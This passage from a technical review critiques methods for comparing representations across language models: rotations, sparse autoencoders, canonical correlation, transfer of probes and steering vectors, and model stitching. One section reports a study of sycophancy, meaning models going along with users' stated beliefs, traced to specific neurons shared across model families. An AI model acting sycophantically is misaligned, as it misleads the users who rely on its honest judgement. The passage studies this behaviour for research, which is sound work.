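McCann fitted each rotation to a single batch of activations and describes no separate batch for scoring it, but this omission is probably not serious. The Pythia batch for training and evaluating the SAEs had 65,536 tokens. If the rotations used all of them, two unrelated models of this width would have a Procrustes score of only about 0.08, assuming independent tokens and equal variance in every direction. The tokens came from only 256 sequences, so the real chance level could be higher, but overfitting alone is unlikely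 to explain a recovery this large.

More seriously, explained variance is too easy a test. McCann also gave the SAE for the bracket-matching model random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the model's real activations. At the internal layers, the SAE explained 94 to 98% of the noise's variance. It explained 98 to 99% for the rotated activations of the sibling models, only slightly more. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations that correspond to no input, as long as their covariance is right. McCann's companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), instead cites the noise result to show how badly the SAE fails without the rotation.

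A rotation could restore the explained variance just by aligning the high-variance directions of two models, even if the models responded differently to individual texts. McCann reports no noise baseline for Pythia. The fit also uses centred activations, and McCann does not report how much of the recovery comes from correcting the mean.

A more demanding test in the same paper compares how individual features respond. McCann ran the same tokens through two Pythia models, encoded both sets of activations with one SAE, and correlated each feature's activations across the tokens. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. With the rotation, 15 to 51% of features had correlations above 0.5. Lining up the high-variance directions alone would be unlikely to produce such an increase, so the models share some structure in how their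 activations vary from one input to the next.

However, a correlation of 0.44 means that only 19% of a feature's variance is shared, which is hard to reconcile with McCann's description of the remaining difference as small. Some of that difference may come from the SAE's threshold, because a small error in an activation can switch a feature on or off. Even so, the result supports partial agreement after a rotation rather than identical features.

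#### Whether the rotation is random

McCann's claim that the rotation R is uniformly random rests mainly on two measurements. The first is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

The distance depends only on the trace of R. A random rotation in 512 dimensions has a trace close to zero, so the expected distance is √1024 = 32, and the measured average was 31.99. The second measurement uses the eigenvalues of R, which give the angles by which R rotates its planes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no difference between these angles and those of random rotations (p ≈ 1.000).

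A rotation fitted to noise would pass both tests. If X and Y are unrelated and normally distributed, with equal variance in every direction, rotating either matrix leaves its distribution unchanged, so every fitted rotation is equally likely. A random-looking R is therefore compatible with both a perfect fit and no relationship between X and Y. It shows only that the two models' coordinates are unrelated, which is already expected for models with independent starting weights because of the residual stream's rotation symmetry.

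Some highly structured maps would pass both tests too. For example, a map that moves every coordinate one place along and the last coordinate to the front has a trace of zero, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32. Its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle, yet it only relabels the coordinates. McCann checked for relabelling separately and found that R was no closer to its nearest permutation than a random rotation would be. That check rules out a pure relabelling but not every other kind of structure. It might also miss a preference for shared axes as slight as the one de Varda and colleagues found.

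The p-value of 1.000 is not especially strong support either. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they are spread more evenly than independent draws and the p-value is too high. In the companion post, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim of uniform randomness in particular.

The distance is more informative when the models share coordinates. McCann compared an early checkpoint of one Pythia model with its final version and found a distance of 16.81 at layer 3. By the formula, this distance means that the diagonal entries of R average 0.72, so many coordinates kept much of their original meaning during training. The result covers only one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it shows that the distance can distinguish models with a shared starting point from models with independent ones.

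#### Why the decoder directions match

McCann also trained an SAE on each Pythia model and compared the decoder directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann considers such matches the standard evidence that two models have the same features, but argues that they are misleading because the SAEs do not transfer from one model to another without a rotation.

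These cosines are inconsistent with a random rotation of learned features. Each SAE has 4,096 features, eight per coordinate. If one model's decoder directions were a random rotation of another's, each direction's best match would have a cosine of only about 0.16. An SAE rebuilds activations by adding up its decoder directions, so when the activations rotate, the directions that best describe them must rotate too. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoder directions line up while the encoder reads from a rotated frame.

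Shared initialisation could resolve the contradiction. If all the SAEs began with the same random decoder directions, and training moved those directions only a little, the directions would match across models whatever the models had learned. A dictionary of nearly random directions might still reconstruct activations well, because it has eight directions for every dimension and training can adapt the encoder. This would also help explain why the SAE for the small model reconstructed noise so well.

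The paper does not specify how McCann initialised the SAEs, so the explanation is a conjecture. It would also need to account for the last layer, where the share of features with a cosine above 0.5 drops to 62%. Training may have moved the decoder directions further from their starting points in that layer, but McCann attributes the drop to differences between the models' unembeddings. Retraining the SAEs from different random seeds or comparing each decoder with its own starting directions would test the conjecture.

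McCann's criticism of decoder cosines does not apply to the study by Lan and colleagues, although McCann's paper lists it among those that rely on them. Most of the study's main comparisons are between models of different widths, for which a decoder cosine is undefined, and Lan and colleagues chose similarity measures that are unaffected by rotation.

In the companion post, McCann proposes that the rotation account would be false if rotating the activations of a much larger model failed to improve the SAE's explained variance. But the SAE reconstructs noise so well that many pairs of models would probably pass that test whether or not they shared features. A better test would compare the fitted rotation with one that matches the two models' principal components in order of variance and ignores which inputs correspond. If the models share features, the fitted rotation should give much higher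 correlations between individual features on held-out texts than the other rotation does.

### What is lost without an autoencoder

Comparing raw activations avoids the quirks of a trained dictionary and can show whether a missing match is due to the dictionary. When a feature's read-out in model A has no match in model B's SAE, a linear read-out of B may still predict it well on held-out texts. In that case, B contains the information but its SAE did not capture it. If no linear read-out predicts it, the result is less conclusive, because thresholded features can correlate more strongly than any linear read-outs.

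The disadvantage of raw alignment is that it does not identify individual features. If ten canonical correlations all equal 0.9, applying the same rotation to the ten matched read-outs in both models gives another ten pairs that correlate at 0.9. CCA therefore finds a shared ten-dimensional space but provides no basis for choosing particular directions within it. An SAE provides one by favoring directions that are active on few inputs. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* regards this sparsity assumption as more realistic than the assumptions behind alignment methods, which specify only which transformations, such as rotations and rescalings, may separate two models.

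Researchers can combine the two approaches by training an SAE on model A alone and fitting a map from model B's raw activations to A's. On new texts, they can apply A's SAE to B's mapped activations and check whether each feature activates on the same tokens as it does in A. This gives researchers specific features to test, and because B needs no SAE, differences between two SAEs cannot affect the result.

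## Tests that move a direction from one model to another

A similarity score compares two sets of activations as a whole. To test whether two models share a particular direction, researchers can take the direction from one model (the source), use a fitted map to transfer it to another (the receiver), and check whether it still works there.

### How a transfer test works

Most of these tests follow the same steps:

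1. Run both models on the same general text, such as sentences from Wikipedia, and fit a linear or affine map between their activations at chosen layers.
2. Find a direction for a concept in the source, for example by subtracting the average activation for negative reviews from the average for positive ones.
3. Carry the direction through the map.
4. Use it in the receiver, either as a probe, which detects the concept, or as a steering direction, which one adds to the activations to change the output.
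5. Compare the result with the receiver's own direction for the concept and with a random direction.

Step 3 differs for probes, which are read-outs, and steering directions, which are displacements. If the fitted map is b ≈ Ma + c, a displacement v becomes Mv, as it would under an invertible map. The rule for read-outs uses M⁻¹, which doesn't exist when the models have different widths, so researchers fit a second regression in the opposite direction, a ≈ Nb + c′, and a read-out w becomes Nᵀw.

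A transfer test is stricter than a similarity score because it tests one specific direction and has an observable result. If two models represent sentiment differently only in low-variance directions, the difference will barely affect a Procrustes score, but it will make the transfer fail.

The test is also looser because a carried direction can work in the receiver without matching the receiver's own direction. If the cosine between the two is only 0.5, doubling the carried direction's length gives the same push along the receiver's own direction. Researchers therefore need to control intervention strength. The fitted map may also exploit the receiver by producing any activations that lead to the right output.

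### Probes and steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both probing and steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They fitted ridge regressions between each pair of models, using activations from 12,800 Wikipedia texts at about 44% of each model's depth. They used these regressions to move truthfulness and sentiment directions both ways between each pair, for a total of 12 tests. To compare steering fairly, they set the strengths so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

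A probe's score is the probability that it gives a higher value to a random text with the concept than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Probes moved from another model kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Moved steering directions had 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 tests. For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question, probes kept 89 to 96% and steering directions 30 to 79%.

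These percentages exaggerate the difference because the receivers' own probes were almost perfect. For example, if the receiver's own probe scores 0.97 and the carried one scores 0.91, the carried probe keeps 87% of the above-chance score but only 71% of the separation between the two classes, measured in standard deviations. Carried probes kept 65 to 79% of that separation for truthfulness and sentiment, and kept more of it than the steering directions did in 9 of the 12 tests. Sadeghi and Becker also defined strong and weak sharing in advance, and nine of the tests were inconclusive by those definitions.

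The method may favour probes too. Regressing all of A's activations on B's and then projecting onto w gives the same result as regressing A's probe score directly on B's activations. The carried probe is therefore the best linear predictor of A's probe score on the fitting text. There is no similar guarantee about how a carried displacement affects the receiver's output. Sadeghi and Becker accept that part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on held-out Wikipedia text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about the concepts.

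Even so, these probes did much better than the forum study's sentiment probe, which fell to chance when moved between two smaller models. Sadeghi and Becker also found that each kind of direction transferred well only with its own rule. A researcher who uses the rule for displacements to move a probe may therefore find no transfer even when the models share the direction.

### Concepts that the map has not seen

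If researchers fit a linear map on concept vectors instead of general text, its success on those same concepts proves little, because a linear map can send any d linearly independent vectors in a d-dimensional space to any targets. Researchers need to test the map on concepts they didn't use to fit it.

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that simple linear transformations can transfer steering vectors between language models, and that a transformation generalises across concepts. They also found that vectors from smaller models could control larger ones.

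Murphy and Brostow ran a larger test of generalisation with the word vectors described earlier, each of which points in the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce a particular word. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with a fitted word. The test covered 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

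A vector for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so Murphy and Brostow measured how each vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. The changes caused by the vector rotated from the other model and those caused by the receiving model's own vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 at 53% depth and 0.72 at 87% depth. An unrestricted linear map gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation reached about 92% of the linear map's correlation at each depth. Rotations fitted on shuffled words gave correlations of zero or less.

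Much of this transfer does not depend on the middle layers. A linear map between the models' unembedding vectors, which ignores those layers, reached 0.68 at both depths. The layers matter more early in the network, at 20 to 33% depth, where vectors computed for the layer itself reached 0.85 to 0.86 and the unembedding vectors reached 0.44 to 0.48.

The correlations compare two interventions in the same receiving model, which is an easier standard to meet than two models responding alike. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vectors, the side effects had a rank correlation of only 0.44 to 0.45 between models.

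How well a rotation scores also depends on what it is compared with. Another experiment moved word vectors between language models and image classifiers trained without any text. The rotation achieved about 85% of the effect of the best linear map, but only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. The best linear map achieved only 23 to 27% of the effect of the model's own vector.

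### From small models to large ones

Models of one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so a linear map should work better between them. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that an affine map relates the hidden states of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They fitted such maps between models of different sizes and used them to steer the larger model with vectors from the smaller one. In one example, they mapped a vector about dogs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model had been continuing a passage about new religions, but with the vector added, it wrote about a dog-catcher, fleas and obedience training.

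Their explanation is that both models store features from one universal space, each through its own linear projection. Mapping the small model's activation to the large model's then means reconstructing the universal features and applying the large model's projection. This works exactly only if the small model keeps everything the large one stores, since no linear map can restore what a projection removed. Steering requires much less, because only the chosen concept's direction has to survive.

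Bello and colleagues also fitted a linear map between the decoder directions of two sparse autoencoders, one for each model, and the error was lower than for random matrices. But the fit pairs features by number (feature 1 with feature 1, and so on), and separately trained autoencoders normally number their features arbitrarily. If the features in each autoencoder shared an average direction, that alone would lower the error somewhat. The steering results are better evidence for the hypothesis.

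*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also fits maps on general internet text between models of different sizes in one family, and reports that they stitch the models together faithfully. Whole sparse autoencoders transferred well enough to shorten the training of new ones. Transferred probes and steering vectors worked without further training only in specific cases. In GPT-2, features tied to meaning transferred differently from features tied to the structure of the text.

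### Anchor coordinates

A transfer test can also avoid fitting a map. The researcher chooses a set of reference texts, called anchors, and describes every activation by its similarity to the anchors' activations in the same model. Two models of any width then have comparable coordinates, one per anchor. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes how these coordinates allow stitching without a trained layer, because a decoder that takes anchor similarities as input can use those from a different encoder.

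Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, applied this idea to directions. They used 300 prompts from 15 benchmarks as anchors, and centred and normalised each anchor's activation. If the resulting activations are the rows of a matrix Z, a unit direction v has the coordinates Zv. They used 100 pairs of contrasting prompts to find a direction for each of ten properties, including sentiment, emotion, mathematics and a safety-related behaviour, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families.

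Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 in anchor coordinates. The average between Gemma and these four was only 0.19, and some directions pointed in opposite ways.

Kim and Han got the 0.79 by trying seven depths for each model and choosing the layer with the highest cosine between families. Repeating that search with mismatched anchors would show how much agreement the selection creates by itself.

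They then left out one model at a time and trained classifiers on the others' anchor coordinates. For the four similar families, the classifiers matched prompts to the ten properties with 83% accuracy, against 10% by guessing. However, most of the properties came from different benchmarks, so a classifier could succeed by recognising a benchmark's style. Separating positive from negative prompts within one benchmark is a better test. The probability of ranking such a pair correctly was 0.88 for positive against negative film reviews and 0.77 for anger against joy. For Gemma, these probabilities were 0.61 and 0.59, and accuracy on the ten-way task was only 16%.

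To steer a model, Kim and Han averaged a direction's coordinates over the source models and multiplied the average, c, by the transpose of the receiver's anchor matrix to get Zᵀc. On the safety-related axis, switching from subtracting this direction to adding it changed how often the held-out Mistral model showed the behaviour by 22 percentage points on familiar prompts and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. Random directions had little effect. In some settings, the transferred direction worked better than Mistral's own, possibly because averaging over several sources removes noise.

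Converting coordinates back to activations distorts the direction. Even if c came from the receiver itself, the result would be ZᵀZv instead of v. Multiplying by ZᵀZ gives more weight to the directions in which the anchors vary most. If v has equal parts in two directions, and the anchors have nine times as much variance in one as in the other, the reconstructed direction has a cosine of 0.78 with v.

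This sensitivity to variance may explain Gemma's poor results. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's activations have far larger norms than Llama's, yet probes transferred to and from Gemma about as well as between the other two models. A fitted regression can rescale each direction, whereas anchor coordinates keep each model's proportions. If a few extreme coordinates dominate the anchors in one model, they will dominate the description of every direction. The comparison is not exact, since Kim and Han used Gemma 2 and Sadeghi and Becker used Gemma 3, but the low cosines do not show that Gemma lacks the directions.

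### Models trained on different languages

Two models that read the same text may have similar activations because of the words they share. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* largely avoids this problem by comparing models that each learned a single language and read translations of the same sentences. The five models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, come from different research groups, and were trained one each on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. At the last layer, linear CKA averaged 0.71 for matching sentences, with a range of 0.61 to 0.84, and 0.18 for mismatched sentences. Names, numbers and punctuation could still contribute to the similarity.

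The CKA score depends on what each row of activations represents. In a set of smaller models, it averaged 0.76 for whole sentences and 0.36 for individual words matched by translation. The mismatched baselines were 0.18 and 0.03, respectively.

The causal tests used smaller models with 125 million parameters, each trained on English, French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. The researchers fitted a rotation for each layer on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences. They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and stored its activation at the last token of the country's name. They gave the receiving model the equivalent prompt about another country, in its own language, and replaced its activation at that country's name with the rotated English one. They made this replacement at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

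The probability of the English prompt's capital rose in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language, and in 76 to 98% when the replacement came from the receiving model itself. It rose in about 50% of cases with random activations that had the same mean and covariance, and in fewer with unrotated English activations.

The paper describes these results as flipping the prediction to the new capital, but its measure counts any increase in that capital's probability as a success, even one from 1% to 2%. The 870 cases for each language are what you get by pairing 30 countries with each other, so they are far from independent. The researchers also chose the starting layer that gave the best result for each language. With a fixed starting layer, rotated activations still beat random ones for all seven types of fact they tried between English and German, and the difference was clear for the four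 types with the most data.

Random activations may be too weak a control, because replacing "France" with a generic representation of some other country could raise the probability of many capitals at once. Inserting the rotated activation for a third country would test whether the effect is specific to the intended country.

Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is a demanding test of the map, because the researchers fitted the rotations on averages over sentences and then applied them unchanged to single words in a different task.

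### Decoding one model's states with another's output layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, moved whole hidden states instead of single directions. At each step, the source model computes its final hidden state from the text so far. An affine map converts this state to the receiver's coordinates, and the receiver's output layer produces the next token. The receiver contributes no other computation. Gorbett and Jana fitted the map for each pair of models by ridge regression on 4,000 examples of instructions or exam questions. They tested 34 pairs, using models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

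Some of the hybrids wrote coherent answers to instructions. Two language models scored the answers out of 10. The successful hybrids scored 3.9 to 4.7, about the same as Qwen2.5-0.5B alone (4.0), while large models on their own scored 6.5 to 7.1. Every hybrid whose source had fewer than 2 billion parameters scored below 2, even when both models came from the same family.

#### Tokenizers

Among the 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated strongly (0.898) with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position. This is probably because the output layer can only produce tokens from the receiver's vocabulary. If the source was about to produce "unhapp" and the receiver has only "un", the mapped state may not favour a sensible token.

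How the activations were paired may add to the effect. Gorbett and Jana matched each receiver token with the source token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, the first one to end after it. When the source token ends later, the source model has processed text that the receiver has not. This happens more often when the tokenizers match less well, which may make the map itself worse.

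The correlation is less informative than its size suggests. The 18 larger pairs in the detailed list fall into two groups, 11 successes that scored at least 3.9 and seven failures that scored below 1.9. Among the successes, the correlation is only about 0.4. All seven failures used a Gemma 3 model, Mistral-7B or Mistral-Nemo as the receiver, and none of the successes did. Tokenizers also don't fully explain the scores. Mistral-Nemo's states scored 4.13 through the output layer of Qwen2.5-14B, but Qwen's states scored 1.86 through Mistral-Nemo's, although the tokenizers match equally well in both directions.

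#### The asymmetry between strong and weak models

Gorbett and Jana also tested five pairs on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker model's states, stronger model's output layer | Stronger model's states, weaker model's output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-270M (22) | Llama3-8B (58) | 20 | 49 |
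| Gemma3-270M (22) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 21 | 68 |
| Llama3.2-1B (42) | Llama3-8B (58) | 36 | 58 |
| Llama3.2-1B (42) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 28 | 69 |
| Llama3-8B (58) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 48 | 68 |

Each hybrid performs roughly like its source. A hybrid that passes Qwen's states through the output layer of a Gemma model answers 68% of questions correctly, though that Gemma model does no better than guessing by itself. These numbers fit Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that the source's capacity limits the result. On average, hybrids scored 6.6 points below their source when the source was the weaker model and 2.8 points below when it was the stronger one. Most of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of hybrid therefore comes from the difference in the sources' own accuracy, and a smaller part comes from the maps.

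This is compatible with the finding that steering vectors from small models can control large ones. In steering, the source model supplies one direction and the receiving model does nearly all the computation, whereas in these hybrids the source model does all the computation before the output layer.

The success with Gemma's output layer also helps explain the effect of tokenizers. Qwen and Gemma have very different tokenizers, and pairs of this kind failed at writing text. But the mismatch hardly matters for an answer such as "B", which needs only one token.

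#### The text used to fit the map

Gorbett and Jana compared maps fitted on different text, using models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained a topic classifier on one model's vectors and applied it to another model's vectors after mapping them. On news articles, a map fitted on similar articles lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. With maps fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews instead, accuracy was 71–86%, compared with 92–93% for the original classifiers. On question classification, accuracy fell from 95–97% to 58–66%.

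Gorbett and Jana consider the map largely independent of the task. The losses suggest it depends on the task more than they claim, which is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that their maps fitted neutral text better than texts about the concepts. Still, in 8 of 12 comparisons, a map fitted on unrelated text did better than a new classifier trained on 64 labelled examples. This means much of the relation between the models carries over.

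### Whether the middle layers are compatible

Gorbett and Jana repeated the multiple-choice test with states from different depths of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. At a quarter, half and three-quarters of the depth, the hybrids answered no questions correctly. At the last layer, accuracy was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the final one or two layers and is not evidence of shared reasoning. In the other transfer tests, however, directions and states carried over at layers well before the final two.

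| Study | What moves | Depth | Later computation in the receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | One direction | 44% | All remaining layers, for steering | 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiver's own direction |
| Murphy and Brostow | One word's vector | 53% | All remaining layers | Correlation of 0.78 with the effects of the receiver's own vector |
| *Cross-Lingual Alignment* | The activation at one word | From a chosen layer to the last | All remaining layers | 66 to 85% success, about 50% by chance |
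| Gorbett and Jana | Every token's activation | 25 to 75% | Output layer only | 0% |

The results are compatible because Gorbett and Jana's middle-layer test measures something else. They mapped a state from the middle of the source model to the middle of the receiver, then applied the receiver's output layer, skipping the layers between. Even a perfect map would produce only the receiver's own middle-layer state, which its output layer may not be able to decode. Researchers who inspect middle layers this way often add a learned correction for that reason. The test lacks a control that decodes the receiver's own middle-layer states through its output layer. If that control also gives 0%, the sweep provides no evidence about whether the models agree.

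The results from the late layers support this reading. One layer before the last, Qwen's states gave 67% through Llama's output layer, while Llama's gave 0% through Qwen's. Gorbett and Jana suggest that mapping from Qwen's 3,584 coordinates to Llama's 4,096 is less sensitive to error than the reverse. Alternatively, Qwen's output layer may depend on a change that its last layer makes, so skipping that layer would ruin the result whichever model the states came from.

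They also report that the maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision at every depth. This figure probably describes how accurately the computer solved the regression equations, because it cannot be an ordinary prediction error. With about 1.55 million pairs of tokens and only a few thousand coordinates, a linear map could fit exactly only if one model's activations were an exact linear function of the other's. The figure therefore does not show that the middle layers match.

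Moving a whole state is also harder than moving a direction. When researchers add a direction from another model, the receiving model keeps its own state, including its record of the grammar, the topic and the recent words. When they replace the whole state, all of this information has to come through the map. Sadeghi and Becker's maps left 30 to 52% of the variance unexplained even on ordinary text. Errors of that size can do less damage when researchers add a single direction than when they replace the whole state at every token.

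For different families, the evidence supports shared directions in the middle layers but leaves open whether whole states are interchangeable. A direct test would map whole states between the middle layers of models from two families and then run all the receiving model's remaining layers. Stitching is faithful between models of one family, which suggests that such a map can work when the tokenizer and training data are the same. At the last layer, linear identifiability gives a separate reason to expect a good map between models with similar predictions.

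### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

Researchers often prefer functional tests because similarity scores can fail to reflect changes in a network's predictions. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites benchmarks in which scores such as CKA and Procrustes barely changed after alterations that badly damaged the predictions, and changed a lot after alterations that did not affect them.

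Functional tests can also mislead. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together image classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched representations from models trained on other tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and the hybrids still worked. Even random noise worked if it formed clusters. Earlier, *Model Stitching* had reported unexpectedly high accuracy for small image networks stitched together.

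Noise can succeed when it is grouped by class. Suppose a receiver recognises ten digits, and the source gives each image a random vector near a centre assigned to its digit. If the ten centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send each one to the receiver's typical activation for that digit. The receiver then classifies every image correctly even though the source contains nothing about the shapes of digits, so success shows only that the source separates the classes.

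The 2025 version of *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts this criticism and compares ways to train the map. Training it to produce correct labels, or to reproduce the receiver's usual outputs, can be too forgiving, because the map may exploit irregularities in how the models reach their decisions. Training it to match the receiver's activations directly can be too strict, because this penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the map so that the hybrid reproduces the receiver's activations in the layers after the stitch.

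A later version of *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the misleading results to a failure to account for invariances, the changes in an input that a model ignores. For example, one classifier might recognise fire engines by their shape and another by their colour. Stitching them together would work on ordinary photographs, but photographs of blue fire engines would reveal the difference.

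*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests another control, which is to stitch from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the map has learned by itself. The paper also proves that a kernel measure of similarity, related to CKA, bounds the error after stitching. High similarity therefore guarantees that stitching will work well, but the experiments with noise show that stitching can also work without it.

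The criticism applies only partly to the language-model studies. Sadeghi and Becker, Murphy and Brostow, and the researchers who compared monolingual models fitted their maps to match activations or word vectors, without using the outcome of the later test. A map fitted to Wikipedia sentences without sentiment labels cannot learn to produce positive reviews. The digit example also depends on having few classes, whereas a language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens.

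A direction carried from one model to another can pass these tests even if the two models track different things. For example, the source model's direction might track positive words, while the receiving model's own direction tracks the writer's opinion. The two agree on most reviews, so a carried probe would do well and a carried steering direction would make the text more positive. But they disagree on a sentence such as "I expected a wonderful film and got this one." Testing the carried probe and the receiving model's own probe on many such sentences would show whether the models share the concept or only a cue that usually accompanies it.

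## How to report an optimised alignment score

The score for a pair of models can support or undermine a claim such as "these models share a sentiment direction". How strongly it does so depends on whether the score is high or low, how it was estimated, and what else the researcher reports.

### High and low bounds

The first canonical correlation, ρ₁, is the highest correlation possible between a linear read-out of one model and a linear read-out of the other. The two models' sentiment read-outs may still disagree when ρ₁ is high.

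A low bound, by contrast, can rule out a claim about a named concept. If two variables correlate with a third at r and r′, they correlate with each other at no less than

rr′ − √((1 − r²)(1 − r′²)).

Two sentiment read-outs that each correlate at 0.9 with human ratings must correlate with each other at at least 0.62. If ρ₁ is 0.5 on the rated texts, at most one of the models can have such a read-out.

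This argument applies only to the texts and class of maps tested. A low ρ₁ does not limit how strongly thresholded features can correlate, and models can still share a particular read-out when their Procrustes score or mean canonical correlation is low.

The bound must also be well estimated. In-sample values lie above ρ₁ on average and held-out values lie below it, so anyone arguing that agreement is low needs the in-sample value. With a million independent inputs to two models of width 4,096, an in-sample first correlation of 0.15 would be strong evidence of very little linear agreement. A held-out correlation of 0.15 from 10,000 inputs would not be strong evidence, because the fit could easily have missed a pair of directions with a much higher correlation.

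High scores are weak evidence about which information two systems share. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) examined how high a similarity score synthetic data must reach before it encodes task variables as well as the neural recordings do. The required score differed between measures and, for a single measure, across the five datasets. CKA could come close to 1, and even cross-validated linear regression could give a high score, without the synthetic data encoding those variables in the same way as the recordings. So no fixed value, such as 0.8, marks good alignment.

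### Common errors

#### Quoting an in-sample maximum as a finding

Studies relating brain measurements to behaviour often fit and test their models on the same people. The review *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* reports that most of the studies it covers did this. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 canonical correlation analyses from 31 publications in this field, and the number of samples per variable alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83.

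A significance test does not fix the problem if it leaves out part of the fitting. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* points out that the original study's test left out the step that selected the brain measures most correlated with symptoms. In the replication, neither of the two near-perfect correlations was significant in a permutation test.

For a true correlation of 0.3, Helmer and colleagues estimate that stable results need about 50 samples per variable. Comparing two models of width 4,096 would then require about 410,000 independent inputs. This is an extrapolation, because their simulations had far fewer variables.

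#### Calling a held-out score an upper bound

Suppose a sentiment read-out of one model has a true correlation of 0.80 with the best linear prediction from another model's 2,304 coordinates. If a researcher fits the prediction by ordinary regression on 3,000 independent, normally distributed inputs, the in-sample correlation will be about 0.96 and the held-out correlation about 0.47. The held-out correlation is therefore not an upper limit on how well the models agree. With 100,000 inputs, both values come within 0.01 of 0.80.

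Helmer and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In the UK Biobank, a large health database, held-out correlations between brain and behaviour rose as the sample grew, and with 20,000 people they matched the in-sample value of about 0.5. The held-out value from a small subsample would therefore have underestimated the maximum correlation.

#### Reporting the first canonical correlation without the mean

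*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (August 2026) reports both, and they differ greatly. It examines sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's stated beliefs, in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. For each model, a sparse classifier selected between 42 and 101 neurons that help distinguish sycophantic responses from others. The researchers reduced these neurons to the principal components that explain 90% of their variance, then ran CCA on matched examples for every pair of models. They did this once with the neurons' activations and once with their normalised contributions to the layer's output. As a control, they repeated the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

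| Data | Neurons | First canonical correlation | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Selected | 0.938 | 0.515 |
| Activations | Random | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Output contributions | Selected | 0.974 | 0.648 |
| Output contributions | Random | 0.817 | 0.233 |

The researchers describe "a shared leading core with model-specific residual dimensions", whereas a score of 0.974 quoted alone would suggest that the models are nearly identical. They caution that the first correlation is not decisive, because random neurons reach 0.667 and 0.817, and they rely more on the difference between the means.

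They attribute the high random values partly to CCA's search for the best pair in a finite sample, but such overfitting probably explains little. Each model has 6,678 examples, and if these are independent, Wachter's law gives a chance level of only 0.24 even for two models with 101 components each. The random neurons' activations more likely reflect real properties of the shared texts, such as length or topic. This makes the random neurons a useful control, because they preserve agreement that shuffling the examples would have removed.

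The mean correlation also depends on the number of components. CCA gives one correlation for each component in the smaller set, and the activation data have between 2 and 22 components per model. If five correlations are perfect and the rest are zero, the mean is 0.50 with ten correlations but 0.25 with twenty. If the 90% rule keeps more components for random neurons than for selected ones, part of the difference between 0.515 and 0.222 could come from averaging over more pairs. Using the same number of components for both, or reporting every correlation, would show whether it does.

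#### Comparing a fitted score with an unfitted one

A researcher might find that model B's activations match model A's closely after a fitted rotation, while A's sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs B's unrotated activations badly. Only the first comparison used the rotation, so the SAE may not be the cause of the difference. To check, the researcher needs to apply A's SAE to B's rotated activations as well. If the SAE explains 90% of their variance, compared with 93% for A's own activations, nearly all of the apparent SAE error came from the missing rotation.

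McCann's Pythia results follow this pattern. *Features of SAEs are universal* recommends reporting the cosine between decoder directions together with the explained variance before and after rotation. The explained variance after rotation also needs a noise baseline.

A similar mistake is to compare a first canonical correlation of 0.95 with an average correlation of 0.6 between matched SAE features. CCA finds the linear combinations of activations that correlate most between the two models, whereas each SAE is trained on one model alone.

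#### Leaving out the search over layers

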